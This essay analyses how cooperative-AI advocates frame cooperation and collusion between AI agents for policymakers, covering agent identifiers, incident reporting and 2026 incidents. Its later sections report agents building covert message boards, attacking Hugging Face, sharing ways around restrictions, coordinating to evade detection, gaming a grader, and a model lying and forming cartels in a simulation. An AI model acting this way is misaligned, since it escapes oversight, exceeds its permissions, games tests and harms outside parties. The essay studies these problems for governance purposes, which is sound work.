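For several years, the field's advocates have asked governments to prepare for both collusion and harmless coordination between AI systems, although researchers still have no reliable way to tell the two apart. Most of these advocates work for or alongside the Cooperative AI Foundation. They have rarely written to governments directly and have mostly used articles, blog posts and conferences that officials attend, so identifying their intended audience takes some judgement.

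### From cooperation to risk

In May 2021, Dafoe and five co-authors published a comment in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Their argument is summarized in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a news item from the University of Waterloo, which employs Larson, one of the co-authors. They argued that AI assistants and recommendation systems deal with billions of people but understand little about them, and that AI systems that engage badly with people could do great damage as they spread through traffic, finance and security. They called for a science of cooperative AI that would promote "mutually beneficial joint action". They doubted that the necessary skills would emerge from other AI research, so they wanted more work on cooperative games, norms, and tools that help parties cooperate. These are requests to scientists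 and research funders, and they concern cooperation between machines and people at least as much as cooperation between machines.

The phrase "mutually beneficial joint action" also describes a cartel quite well from its members' point of view. A few months earlier, in their 2020 agenda, Dafoe and colleagues had recommended a precise scope for "Cooperative AI" so that the term would not acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and absorb neighbouring ideas such as trustworthy AI. They defined it as research that helps individuals, "humans and machines", to improve their joint welfare. The goal is precise, but an official who hears the term still has to ask who is supposed to cooperate with whom.

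Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, started from a different question in a talk to AI safety researchers in December 2023. Hammond asked "is cooperation really desirable?" and answered that it often is. The danger is that agents fail to cooperate where cooperation is desirable or collude where it isn't. Both messages therefore follow from one question, whose answer depends on the setting. Hammond also mentioned plans to propose multi-agent safety tests to the AI Safety Institute that the British government was then setting up. Researchers seem to have little trouble combining the two messages. For example, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, had Hammond present in a working group on preventing collusion, with a biography about "how to make AI systems more cooperative".

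*Cooperative AI and Governance*, a September 2024 post by the Cooperative AI Foundation about discussions at a retreat in California, puts both messages in one sentence: developers fine-tuning a model should include "pro-social cooperative behaviour while reducing possible collusive, coercive, or deceptive behaviours". The word "pro-social" separates the good kind of cooperation from the bad. The advice depends on training being able to increase one while reducing the other, and there was little evidence for this in 2024. The best evidence since then, the training experiment by Luo and colleagues, covers one narrow game. The post's practical policy suggestions are IDs for AI agents, tools to track what they do, and test environments in which several agents interact. The foundation expected private companies to build much of this.

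In the same post, the foundation also uses "cooperation" to mean cooperation between people. Negotiators often can't offer a compromise because they would lose face at home. Each side could instead tell an AI mediator in confidence what it would accept. If the positions overlap, the negotiation can succeed. Otherwise, the mediator erases everything both sides told it. This may well appeal to diplomats, but it might also appeal to two companies that want to agree on a price without leaving a record.

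By February 2025 the foundation was emphasizing danger first, as the title *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* shows. Hammond and colleagues recommend that governments fund research, support tests with several agents, require better documentation, help build infrastructure, consider restrictions and settle who is liable for harm. They argue that companies will not do enough by themselves, because many of these risks are collective action problems, in which each party would rather leave the effort to others.

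Some of the recommendations require institutions to cooperate. For example, rival developers may have to test their agents together, since the agents will meet in the real world, but the developers may not want to reveal commercial secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments help with this "coordination", as they call it, through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They make the positive case for cooperation between AI agents in the neighbouring pages on technical safety, where they want more work on systems that can "cooperate to reach jointly beneficial outcomes on behalf of their principals". The governance pages mostly describe risks to manage. That suits regulators, but officials who read only those pages will miss the case for cooperation, which is addressed to researchers.

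### Ships and red lines

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), who both work for the foundation, compared AI agents with cargo ships in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, an article for the online magazine Tech Policy Press. They wrote that shipping depends on navigation rules, maritime law and a system that tracks every vessel's position, speed and ownership, whereas AI agents are "currently virtually invisible". They called for registries of AI models, unique IDs, central incident reporting, and protocols through which agents can communicate and resolve conflicts. They addressed Europe in particular because they saw a lack of regulation in Britain and an unclear situation in the United States. They welcomed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interacting agents.

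One of their headings concerns infrastructure and standards for "safe AI cooperation", and the shipping analogy makes such cooperation look plainly good. Two captains who meet in a strait both want to avoid a collision, and nobody on shore loses when they succeed. Because no third party is harmed, the analogy doesn't illustrate collusion. The shipping industry could provide an example, since the European Commission once had container lines stop announcing planned price rises. A public tracking system would not have prevented those announcements, and it could help shipping lines monitor how much capacity their rivals put to sea.

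Collusion came up more directly at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. The Future Society, the non-profit that runs this series of meetings on AI governance, lists officials from the European Commission, the UK AI Security Institute and NATO among the participants. In a private session, policymakers, diplomats and technical experts discussed "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that everyone should treat as unacceptable. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), the foundation's representatives pointed out that several agents could each do something harmless and together create, for example, a biological threat. They also raised collusion "between AI agents to manipulate users". They concluded that anyone who monitors red lines has to watch groups of agents as well as single models.

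In its account of the meeting, the foundation uses "cooperate" for people, whom AI tools should help to "find their way and cooperate in our increasingly complex world". If people cooperate and AI agents collude, the two messages can't contradict each other. Diplomats could probably accept this distinction easily, but it leaves out research on making AI agents cooperate with one another. Collusion to manipulate users is also an easy case, because almost everyone already agrees that it is bad. A red line against collusion in general would need a threshold that monitors can observe, and researchers have not yet agreed on a definition.

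### A submission to the European Commission

The clearest direct request to a government concerns incident reports. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission published draft guidance on this duty and asked for comments (*AI Act*, 2025). Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz made a submission and explained their objections in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026). They objected that the draft assumed each incident was caused by one faulty system and one event. They wanted the Commission to recognise harm that arises when systems interact, or that builds up over many small events, and to let outside researchers, users and whistleblowers report it.

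Fernández Ashman and colleagues begin with the pricing software at German petrol stations. Their later examples include the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading cut market values by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes, and GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents emptied a lake by overfishing. The fishing agents cooperated too badly and the pricing software too well, but both cases count as "multi-agent incidents", so a regulator who collects reports of harm can treat them alike without deciding whether AI agents should cooperate more or less. They mention a positive aim only near the end, when they call for "transparent, cooperative and accountable AI-to-AI interactions".

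This is probably the best use of the risk-first approach, because the request covers both problems. But someone who stops reading halfway will have learned that interactions between AI systems are dangerous, and may conclude that the systems should interact less. Keeping agents apart would make some collusion harder, but it would also make it harder for them to share a resource such as a lake, since communication was essential to restraint in GovSim.

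The foundation does not appear to have answered a comparable American request, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, wanted advice on how to develop and deploy AI agents securely. CCC and CRA (2026), two linked bodies that represent American computing researchers, did answer, and warned of cascading failures in multi-agent systems. The Frontier Model Forum gave its own two-sided message in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), writing that multi-agent interaction "raises new risks, as well as opportunities for defenders". In security, unlike in markets, it is obvious which side is the good one, so the forum can praise interaction between agents without seeming to praise collusion.

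### "Safe interaction" and the five-point memo

Funders described the same project in two ways when they opened a joint research call worth up to $10 million in June 2026. The call is aimed at researchers, and its rules exclude lobbying and any research that focuses on advocating a particular law, but one of the funders, ARIA, is a British government agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* mentions opportunities for cooperation, then lists new failure modes, starting with "collusion, conflict, destabilising dynamics". In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind asks that agents interact "safely and predictably" and uses neither "cooperation" nor "collusion". The Cooperative AI Foundation used similar wording in the title of *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*.

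"Safe interaction" avoids the confusion, because agents can interact safely whether they are cooperating or competing, but it does not clearly rule out collusion. Two sellers that keep matching each other's high prices behave predictably, and most people would not call them unsafe. "Multi-agent stability" has the same weakness, because a cartel that lasts is stable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), that principle is taking hold across official frameworks for AI agents. An official who took either phrase literally could leave a cartel alone.

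The foundation is much more open about the tension when it writes for researchers. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post on the foundation's website, asks for agents that "unlock the benefits of coordination but don't begin secretly colluding", and explains why training makes this difficult. Developers train some agents to take direction from another agent. OpenAI believes this was an important reason its agents learned to defer to others, and an agent that defers easily may abandon its own task for whatever a group is doing.

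Competitive training has other side effects. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to that training and to business-specific training, and it disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. Developers therefore can't prevent collusion simply by making agents more competitive, because competitive training may also lead agents to form cartels.

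A week after Anderson's post, the foundation published a memo for a policy audience. It grew out of a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and 40 experts took part. In its summary, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, the foundation lists five areas for action:

- identify agents through standard IDs and registries
- evaluate how they behave with other systems
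- monitor them continuously and contain problems automatically
- report incidents early
- use liability, insurance and procurement rules as incentives

The page lists "conflict, collusion and adversarial influence" among the risks to test for. A list like this doesn't require an explanation of how collusion relates to the cooperation in the foundation's name. The format keeps the page clear, but the page omits the trade-off that Anderson had described a week earlier.

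The summary also mentions encouraging "responsible behaviour and cooperation across the AI ecosystem". This probably means cooperation between organisations, since liability and insurance act on companies, but a reader could as easily read it as cooperation between AI systems. The foundation lists shared terminology among the field's basic needs, and this ambiguity is a good example of why it is needed.

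The table compares the main communications. The leading word is a judgement based on titles and openings.

| Communication | Main audience | Leading word | Who should cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* comment, May 2021 | Scientists and funders | Cooperation | AI systems with people and with each other |
| Governance post, September 2024 | Researchers and policymakers | Governance | AI agents; people, with AI's help |
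| Hammond and colleagues, February 2025 | Researchers and policymakers | Risk | AI agents; developers and states |
| Shipping article, August 2025 | European policymakers | Governance | AI agents; states |
| Athens Roundtable, December 2025 | Officials and diplomats | Risk | People, with AI's help |
| Article on incident reports, January 2026 | European Commission | Incidents | AI agents |
| Research call, June 2026 | Researchers | Safety | AI agents of different owners |
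| Memo summary, September 2026 | Policymakers and industry | Governance | Probably organisations |

### Identifiers and communication standards

Advocates can serve both messages with a single request, and the one they favour most is for agent identifiers. They made it in the 2024 post, the 2025 report, the shipping article and the memo. Hammond and colleagues give both reasons when they write that IDs could enable "improved monitoring and the establishment of trust among agents". Others have taken up the request. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), for example, pairs identifiers with protocols for communication between agents.

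An identifier could be a watermark on an image or a short header on a request to a website. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains that a unique identifier would link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and deployer. A regulator needs this information to investigate ten sellers whose prices move together, because it has to know whose agents they are and whether all ten run on the same model. But *Visibility into AI Agents* also suggests that identifiers may have to "be visible to other agents". Engineers want this so that agents from different vendors can work together. In *ACPs* (2025), a design for a network of agents, the agents use identifiers to check who they are dealing with.

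The two sellers from the earlier example show what this visibility can do. With a discount factor of 0.6, undercutting gains a seller 5 at once, but the punishment costs it 4 in every later round, or 4 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6 in today's terms. Now suppose the sellers trade in a large online marketplace, where a seller can undercut, drop its name and come back as a newcomer whom the others treat as a partner in good standing. If the others recognise it with probability *q*, its expected loss is only 6*q*. High prices then last only if

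6*q* ≥ 5, or *q* ≥ 5/6, which is about 83%.

A permanent identifier that every agent can read raises *q* to 1 and makes the cartel stable. The two fishing firms had the same payoffs as the cartel's members, so the identifier would make their catch limit stable too. This shared measure therefore doesn't resolve the tension between promoting cooperation and warning against collusion, because it supports whichever agreement the agents have reason to make.

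An identifier that only the regulator can read would not change *q*. Competing sellers could trade under temporary names while the marketplace keeps a confidential list of their identities, and agents that share a river could see each other's full record. This would separate the two uses fairly well, although honest sellers would have to rely on the marketplace to vouch for their partners. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves many of these choices as research questions, such as when an ID should link to information about the user and whether anyone who has an agent's ID may contact the agent. The second question matters for collusion because the members of a cartel first have to find each other.

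Even a temporary name might reveal too much if it comes with a description of the agent, such as the model it runs on. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, agents often needed only a partial view of their opponent to cooperate.

Identifiers are also less useful for monitoring than the requests suggest. An ID is of little use once somebody has copied or altered the agent, which is the problem that Idowu and colleagues raised about bans. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes revoking the credentials and freezing the deposits of an agent that breaks trust. But somebody has to detect the breach first, and the paper lists collusion detectors among the things that researchers still "need" to develop. Such a detector might search transaction records for circular deals or for clusters of supposedly independent sellers with suspicious prices. Until it exists,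 a regulator can use identifiers to list the suspects but not to work out which of them colluded. Agents, meanwhile, can use the same identifiers to recognise each other from the day the IDs are issued.

Standards for communication between agents can also help with both cooperation and oversight. If every message has a fixed format, a monitor can read it more easily, and agents from different companies are less likely to misunderstand each other. A marketplace could choose a format with fields for goods and prices but no room to discuss future plans. That would probably slow collusion, though it wouldn't stop silent price-matching like that in Anthropic's market.

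Security measures can make oversight harder. *ACPs* calls for confidential sessions between agents. Confidentiality keeps out thieves, but it also keeps out regulators unless somebody stores a log. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes ARIA's research programme as aiming for infrastructure that lets agents enter into contracts "without intermediaries". Removing intermediaries saves the parties trouble, but an intermediary such as a marketplace is sometimes the only outsider that sees a deal.

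Hammond and colleagues also proposed a way to undo what agents have done. This would let people repair harm more easily, but it would also weaken agreements, because an agent whose payments others can reverse can't make a very firm promise to either a cartel or an honest partner.

Hammond and colleagues also argue that developers have good reason to build communication protocols themselves, because agents that can talk to each other are more useful and bring in more revenue. Developers have less reason to build tools for monitoring and incident reporting, which may justify public support for those tools. If so, a government that funds "agent infrastructure" in general will partly pay for things that companies would have built anyway, and the result will favour trust among agents over oversight of them. It would make more sense to request public money specifically for logs, detectors and incident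 reports, along with a rule that an inspector must be able to read every identifier. Incident reports also have an advantage over identifiers, because a confidential report to a regulator does not help agents find or recognise each other.

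## What policymakers and the public made of the two messages

Ambiguous wording in the advocates' texts doesn't prove that officials who hear "cooperative AI" picture AI systems working together against people.

A fair test would have officials read one of the field's texts and then decide whether the AI agents of two water companies may discuss how much each will draw from a river, and whether the agents of two competing sellers may discuss their prices. Someone who understood both messages would allow the first and forbid the second. Someone who takes "cooperation" to mean AIs plotting against people would forbid both, and someone who understood only the case for cooperation might allow both. A second group would have to answer without reading the text, because many officials would probably get both decisions right from general knowledge.

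Letters, policy documents and news stories are weaker evidence than such a test would be. They show which words people chose, usually in response to an incident rather than to anything the field had written. People who read the field's texts and described their own reactions provide more direct evidence, even when they are not officials.

### Two specialist readers

In April 2024, after almost a year at the Cooperative AI Foundation, Cecilia Elena Tilli wrote about what had been confusing about the field. While preparing for the job interview, Tilli had collected definitions of cooperative AI but still had no clear idea of what the field included or left out. Tilli later decided that this was because researchers in such a new field had not yet agreed on a definition, not because anyone had failed to explain it.

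Tilli also described reading the field's list of four abilities shortly after an introductory course in AI safety. At least three sounded dangerous to Tilli, because deception, manipulation and extortion need them too. Tilli still had this worry after a year in the field, but argued that AI systems are gaining these abilities anyway, mostly through work outside the field, so researchers in cooperative AI should study them and favour their beneficial uses.

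One reader replied with the more specific concern that more cooperative AI systems might be more likely to collude in ways that defeat an otherwise effective safety measure. Tilli agreed, and pointed out that the foundation's current call for grant proposals listed detecting and preventing collusion as a priority. The reader had not known that anyone was working on this, and had earlier mentioned the idea to a couple of researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. It had seemed new to them as well.

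Neither Tilli nor the reader mistook cooperation for collusion. Both correctly noticed the dual use, and the reader did so without help from the field. But the reader did not know that the field was already warning about collusion. If officials are similar, the advocates' problem is that the warning isn't reaching them, and repeating it more often would help more than finding a new name for cooperation.

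But officials may differ from Tilli and the reader, who were specialists already worried about AI safety and who wrote before the foundation's 2025 report raised collusion with a policy audience. Another reader thanked Tilli for mentioning the dual use and asked how people in the field deal with it in practice, which suggests that even a sympathetic reader wanted more than an acknowledgement.

### An Australian report on AI agents

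Policy documents show which parts of the two messages reached governments. A useful example is the report that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, published on 10 August 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources paid for the report, which is written for policymakers, companies that deploy agents, and safety researchers.

Reid and colleagues do keep collusion apart from other failures, even from coordinated deception. But the structure of the report follows another question: who governs the agents? They distinguish three tiers:

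| Tier | Who governs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | It can change any part of the system by itself |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Each loses that power, and their incentives may conflict |
| Open environments | No central authority | Failures can spread through whole populations of agents |

If two agents that belong to one warehouse company fail to cooperate and keep blocking each other's way, the company can fix the problem by changing either agent. Two sellers' agents that keep prices high in an online marketplace are a problem for the second tier, because neither seller can or wants to change the other's agent. Controls at this tier include the price monitoring and compulsory data sharing described earlier. On the open internet, controls depend on public infrastructure and collective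 action, which no single organisation can provide.

Under this arrangement, officials can start by asking who is able to act, a question governments are used to, without first deciding whether AI agents should cooperate more or less. The drawback for anyone who wants to promote cooperation is that officials can learn from the tier who holds the controls, but not whether to use them to bring the agents together or keep them apart. The water companies and the sellers from the opening test could both fall under federated governance.

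The executive summary uses neither "cooperation" nor "collusion". It refers to failures that emerge when agents interact, so an official who reads only the summary will learn that such interaction is risky but will not see either of the field's two messages stated explicitly. The introduction mentions "colluding" once, in a note on terminology.

"Coordination" and related words appear more often, with at least three meanings. The introduction mentions agents "interoperating and coordinating with each other" as a normal part of business. It later lists "steganographic coordination", in which agents hide messages inside innocent-looking text to escape monitoring. It also says the document will locate "coordination gaps", problems that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions of them can solve. A careful reader can tell the three meanings apart from context, but the word refers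 to something useful in one place and something dangerous a page later, in a document the authors wrote partly to give different audiences a shared framework.

The report is weak evidence of what officials thought, because researchers wrote it. The department funded it, but a disclaimer states that publication does not commit the Australian government to any course of action, and Reid and colleagues say they make no policy recommendations. The report therefore shows that researchers can give a government a clear account of collusion, but not that anyone in the department read it that way.

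Other official texts also emphasise the risks. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back. By their account, this second edition covers agents in much more detail than the first. It finds that agents pose risks because people have fewer chances to step in when one fails, and that interactions between agents add to those risks. NIST's request for advice on agents was purely about security. These texts suggest that officials who deal with AI agents mostly encounter the subject as a set of risks. They do not show that officials reject cooperation, since nobody should expect a safety report or a request about security to praise it.

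### OpenAI's account of the July attack

Events in the summer of 2026 gave officials and the public a much more vivid picture of AI agents acting together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, describes how agents in a test of hacking ability came to attack Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and meant most of them to work alone. In May, during training, one agent left a note in a shared system to ask whether others had found a missing file. Other agents discovered they could leave messages there too, and the system became a message board. OpenAI cleared the board in early July without realising its significance, and agents soon rebuilt it. They divided up the work and traded favours, and some called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". Eventually they attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to their test.

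Hard tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents' efforts did not improve their scores. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they had read online about a stricter version of the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI used it.

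OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In the same account, it wrote that "agent communication is not problematic behavior on its own", since it also trains and sells systems in which agents work on a shared task. That view is close to the field's own position, and it reached a far larger audience than the field's papers do. OpenAI has a commercial reason to defend communication between agents, but it also admitted that it believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training agents to work together, which does not flatter its products. If so, training agents to cooperate in wanted ways also led them to cooperate in unwanted ways, as critics of the field had feared.

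The messages also don't fit a simple story about plotting machines. One agent paused because nobody had asked it to harm Hugging Face's real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and carried on. Other agents refused to take part once they saw what the group was doing. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited objections, another objected that this would be manipulation. Some took destructive action to stop the group from moving private data.

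OpenAI concluded that its agents were not choosy enough about whom they worked with. It is now training them to distrust instructions from anyone without authority to give them. This could reduce collusion without reducing communication, but it seems less likely to help with two sellers' agents, because each has its owner's full authority to seek higher profits.

### The wiki and the word "collude"

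A second case became public on 4 September. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026), by Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on an old German wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents used the wiki to swap answers to a timed web-lookup task and share ways around their restrictions.

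Von Arx and colleagues think that the wiki agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) explained that the wiki agents had permission to read the web, whereas the others first had to break out of a closed system. The investigators acknowledged that they had only the posts, not the agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI holds, and that they could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

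The researchers chose the word "colluded" and immediately defined it by what the agents' developers had intended. Others sometimes repeated the word without the definition. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) kept the definition almost intact but attached it to "collaboration". Readers of the Chinese news agency's English service would therefore learn that the researchers had described collaboration. The change was small, but it blurred the difference between the two terms and made the behaviour sound better.

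In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison also chose a mild verb, writing that the agents exchanged messages to collaborate on the test, though he described the episode as an accidental cyberattack. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, saw it as agents inventing their own means of communication and suggested that such escapes may become normal.

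OpenAI used yet another set of terms. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (Riley, 2026) reports that, in a statement on 5 September, the company called the episode the "wiki incident" and classed it as misalignment. OpenAI said it had not told the public about the wiki earlier because it had long treated misalignment as a subject for research papers. The break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone through its normal process for security incidents.

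"Misalignment" accurately describes the relation between each agent and OpenAI, since the agents did what their developer did not want, but it leaves out the relation between the agents, which is the subject of cooperative AI. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), which covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework, also focused on obedience. The reports were about agents "going rogue", and the case in the headline involved an agent that removed its "obligation to be subservient".

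On 11 September, Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, discussed the incidents together in a post titled *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* The title lists coordination beside two kinds of dishonesty, but the text is more careful and says that the agents coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified", such as cyberattacks. At about the same time, Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation mentioned "the benefits of coordination". Someone who saw only Bengio's title and that phrase could well think that the foundation wanted more of what Bengio was warning about, though this does not show that any official thought so.

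### What officials asked for

In August, before the wiki story broke, 51 US House Democrats signed two letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. They also called for hearings, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), described agents that had built a message board "to coordinate between themselves" while they looked for security flaws and chances to cheat. He said they had also coordinated to avoid detection, with some planning to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Most of his complaints, however, were about OpenAI, including reports that it had restricted an independent audit and that its newest model was harder to audit than earlier ones.

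Blumenthal wanted mandatory independent audits, and pointed to a bill he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy information about them before deployment. It would also have the department collect data on the likelihood of serious incidents, including people losing control of an AI system.

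Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this showed that voluntary rules were not enough.

These statements come directly from officials, who are the right audience to study, but we can learn little from them about whether the two messages caused confusion. In both incidents, agents acted together against their developer's wishes, and in one they also harmed an outside company. This would have alarmed an official who understood both messages as well as one who regards any cooperation between AI systems as a plot. Either official could also support audits and disclosure rules. To tell the two officials apart, we would need their reactions to a harmless case, such as delivery robots that let each other pass.

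Blumenthal's description was fairly precise. The senator objected to the agents coordinating to evade detection, cheat and break into other firms, an objection that doesn't apply to coordination with better aims. One letter is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the claim that officials can't tell cooperation from collusion.

### How the press described the agents

Coverage for general readers was more colourful. *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026), published in BBC Science Focus in November, describes how agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and organised a "conspiracy" to cheat. It concludes that AI agents would "stop at nothing" to reach their goal. This contradicts OpenAI's account, in which some agents stopped when they saw that the group was attacking a real company. The article is mainly about deception, especially whether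 people will be able to tell when an AI system is lying.

The table shows the wording of these accounts side by side. The accounts cover two incidents, and several of the writers also used other words.

| Who | Incident | What the agents did together |
|---|---|---|
| Von Arx and colleagues | Wiki | Colluded |
| Xinhua | Wiki | Collaborated |
| Willison | Wiki | Collaborated |
| Riley | Wiki | Coordinated |
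| Clark | Wiki | Created their own communication system |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Communicated without authorisation, collaborated |
| Blumenthal | Both | Coordinated |
| Bengio | Incidents of recent months | Coordinated |
| Santos Paulo | Hugging Face | Organised a conspiracy |

Only "colluded" and "conspiracy" imply wrongdoing on their own. People also use the other words for good teamwork, and the writers conveyed disapproval by calling the agents "rogue" or by saying what they coordinated for. So the incidents may have given "coordinate" and "collaborate" negative connotations, which would be awkward for a field that needs those words for its positive message. They did not simply make "collusion" the public's word for AI agents acting together. Nine accounts are far too few to establish a trend, and some of the writers had read one another's work.

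News stories can also show some agents cheating and others reporting it. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, described a test in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to fool the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, but around a quarter reported the cheating. The story gives readers a reason to doubt that AI agents always stick together against people.

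Some members of the public began searching for agent activity themselves. Within hours of the wiki report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was using an AI agent to look for other sites that agents had used. Volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of a few posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. The volunteers were enthusiasts, so their excitement is a poor guide to public opinion, but their group's name does show how quickly "swarm" caught on as a term for what they were looking for.

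### Earlier scares about AI systems talking to each other

Newspapers had treated conversation between AI systems as sinister long before 2026. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot valued the items differently, which made this a mixed-motive setting. In some training runs the bots drifted from English into repetitive phrases, because nothing in their training rewarded them for writing like people. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with humans, so they changed the training to keep the bots using English. Several news outlets then reported that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language, as if the company had stopped something dangerous just in time.

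This is probably the best example from the press of an audience seeing a plot in research on cooperation. The bots were learning to make deals, which was the purpose of the experiment, and no outsider lost anything. People were frightened because they could not understand the conversation, which is slightly different from fearing collusion. A clearer definition of "cooperation" would not have calmed them, though readable messages might have.

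A more recent scare followed the launch of Moltbook, a site like Reddit on which AI agents appeared to talk among themselves. In some posts, agents seemed to demand privacy, and even the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was impressed. iAfrica reported that security researchers later traced the apparent organising to human activity and weak security.

The 2026 incidents differ from these two. On Moltbook, people were behind what looked like independent organising by AI agents, and the 2017 bots had done nothing wrong. OpenAI, however, confirmed that its agents had organised themselves and broken into another company. Sceptical officials who remember the earlier stories may underrate the later ones, while officials who remember only the later ones may be too suspicious of negotiating bots like those of 2017.

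### Competition officials and the two messages

Some officials may never have seen the two messages as contradictory. Competition law has separated acceptable cooperation from collusion for decades, and the people who enforce it see no conflict between banning price-fixing and allowing joint research or shared technical standards.

For example, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. An exempt agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. It must also give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only necessary restrictions, and leave room for substantial competition.

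The second condition extends the test to outsiders, or at least to those who buy the product. The price deal between the two sellers in the earlier example would fail immediately. The fishing firms' catch limit is harder to judge, because it might keep fish on sale for years but raise the price in the meantime. Competition officials are used to arguing about cases like this, so the message that AI agents should cooperate in some settings and not in others would not be new to them.

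Legislators who learned about AI agents from a cyberattack have no such training, and neither do most newspaper readers. In security, an unexpected message between two systems that should be separate is almost by definition a sign of trouble. The same briefing on cooperation and collusion could therefore seem obvious to a competition authority but baffling, or even alarming, to a cybersecurity committee. This is a guess, but researchers could check it fairly cheaply by giving the two-question test to officials from both.

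Familiarity with competition law can also mislead officials. A finding of collusion usually requires an agreement, or at least some contact that replaces competition with practical cooperation. Companies that only watch and adapt to each other's prices usually break no rule. An official who knows this law would readily accept that some cooperation is good and some is not, but might then decide that two pricing agents that never exchange a message have not colluded.
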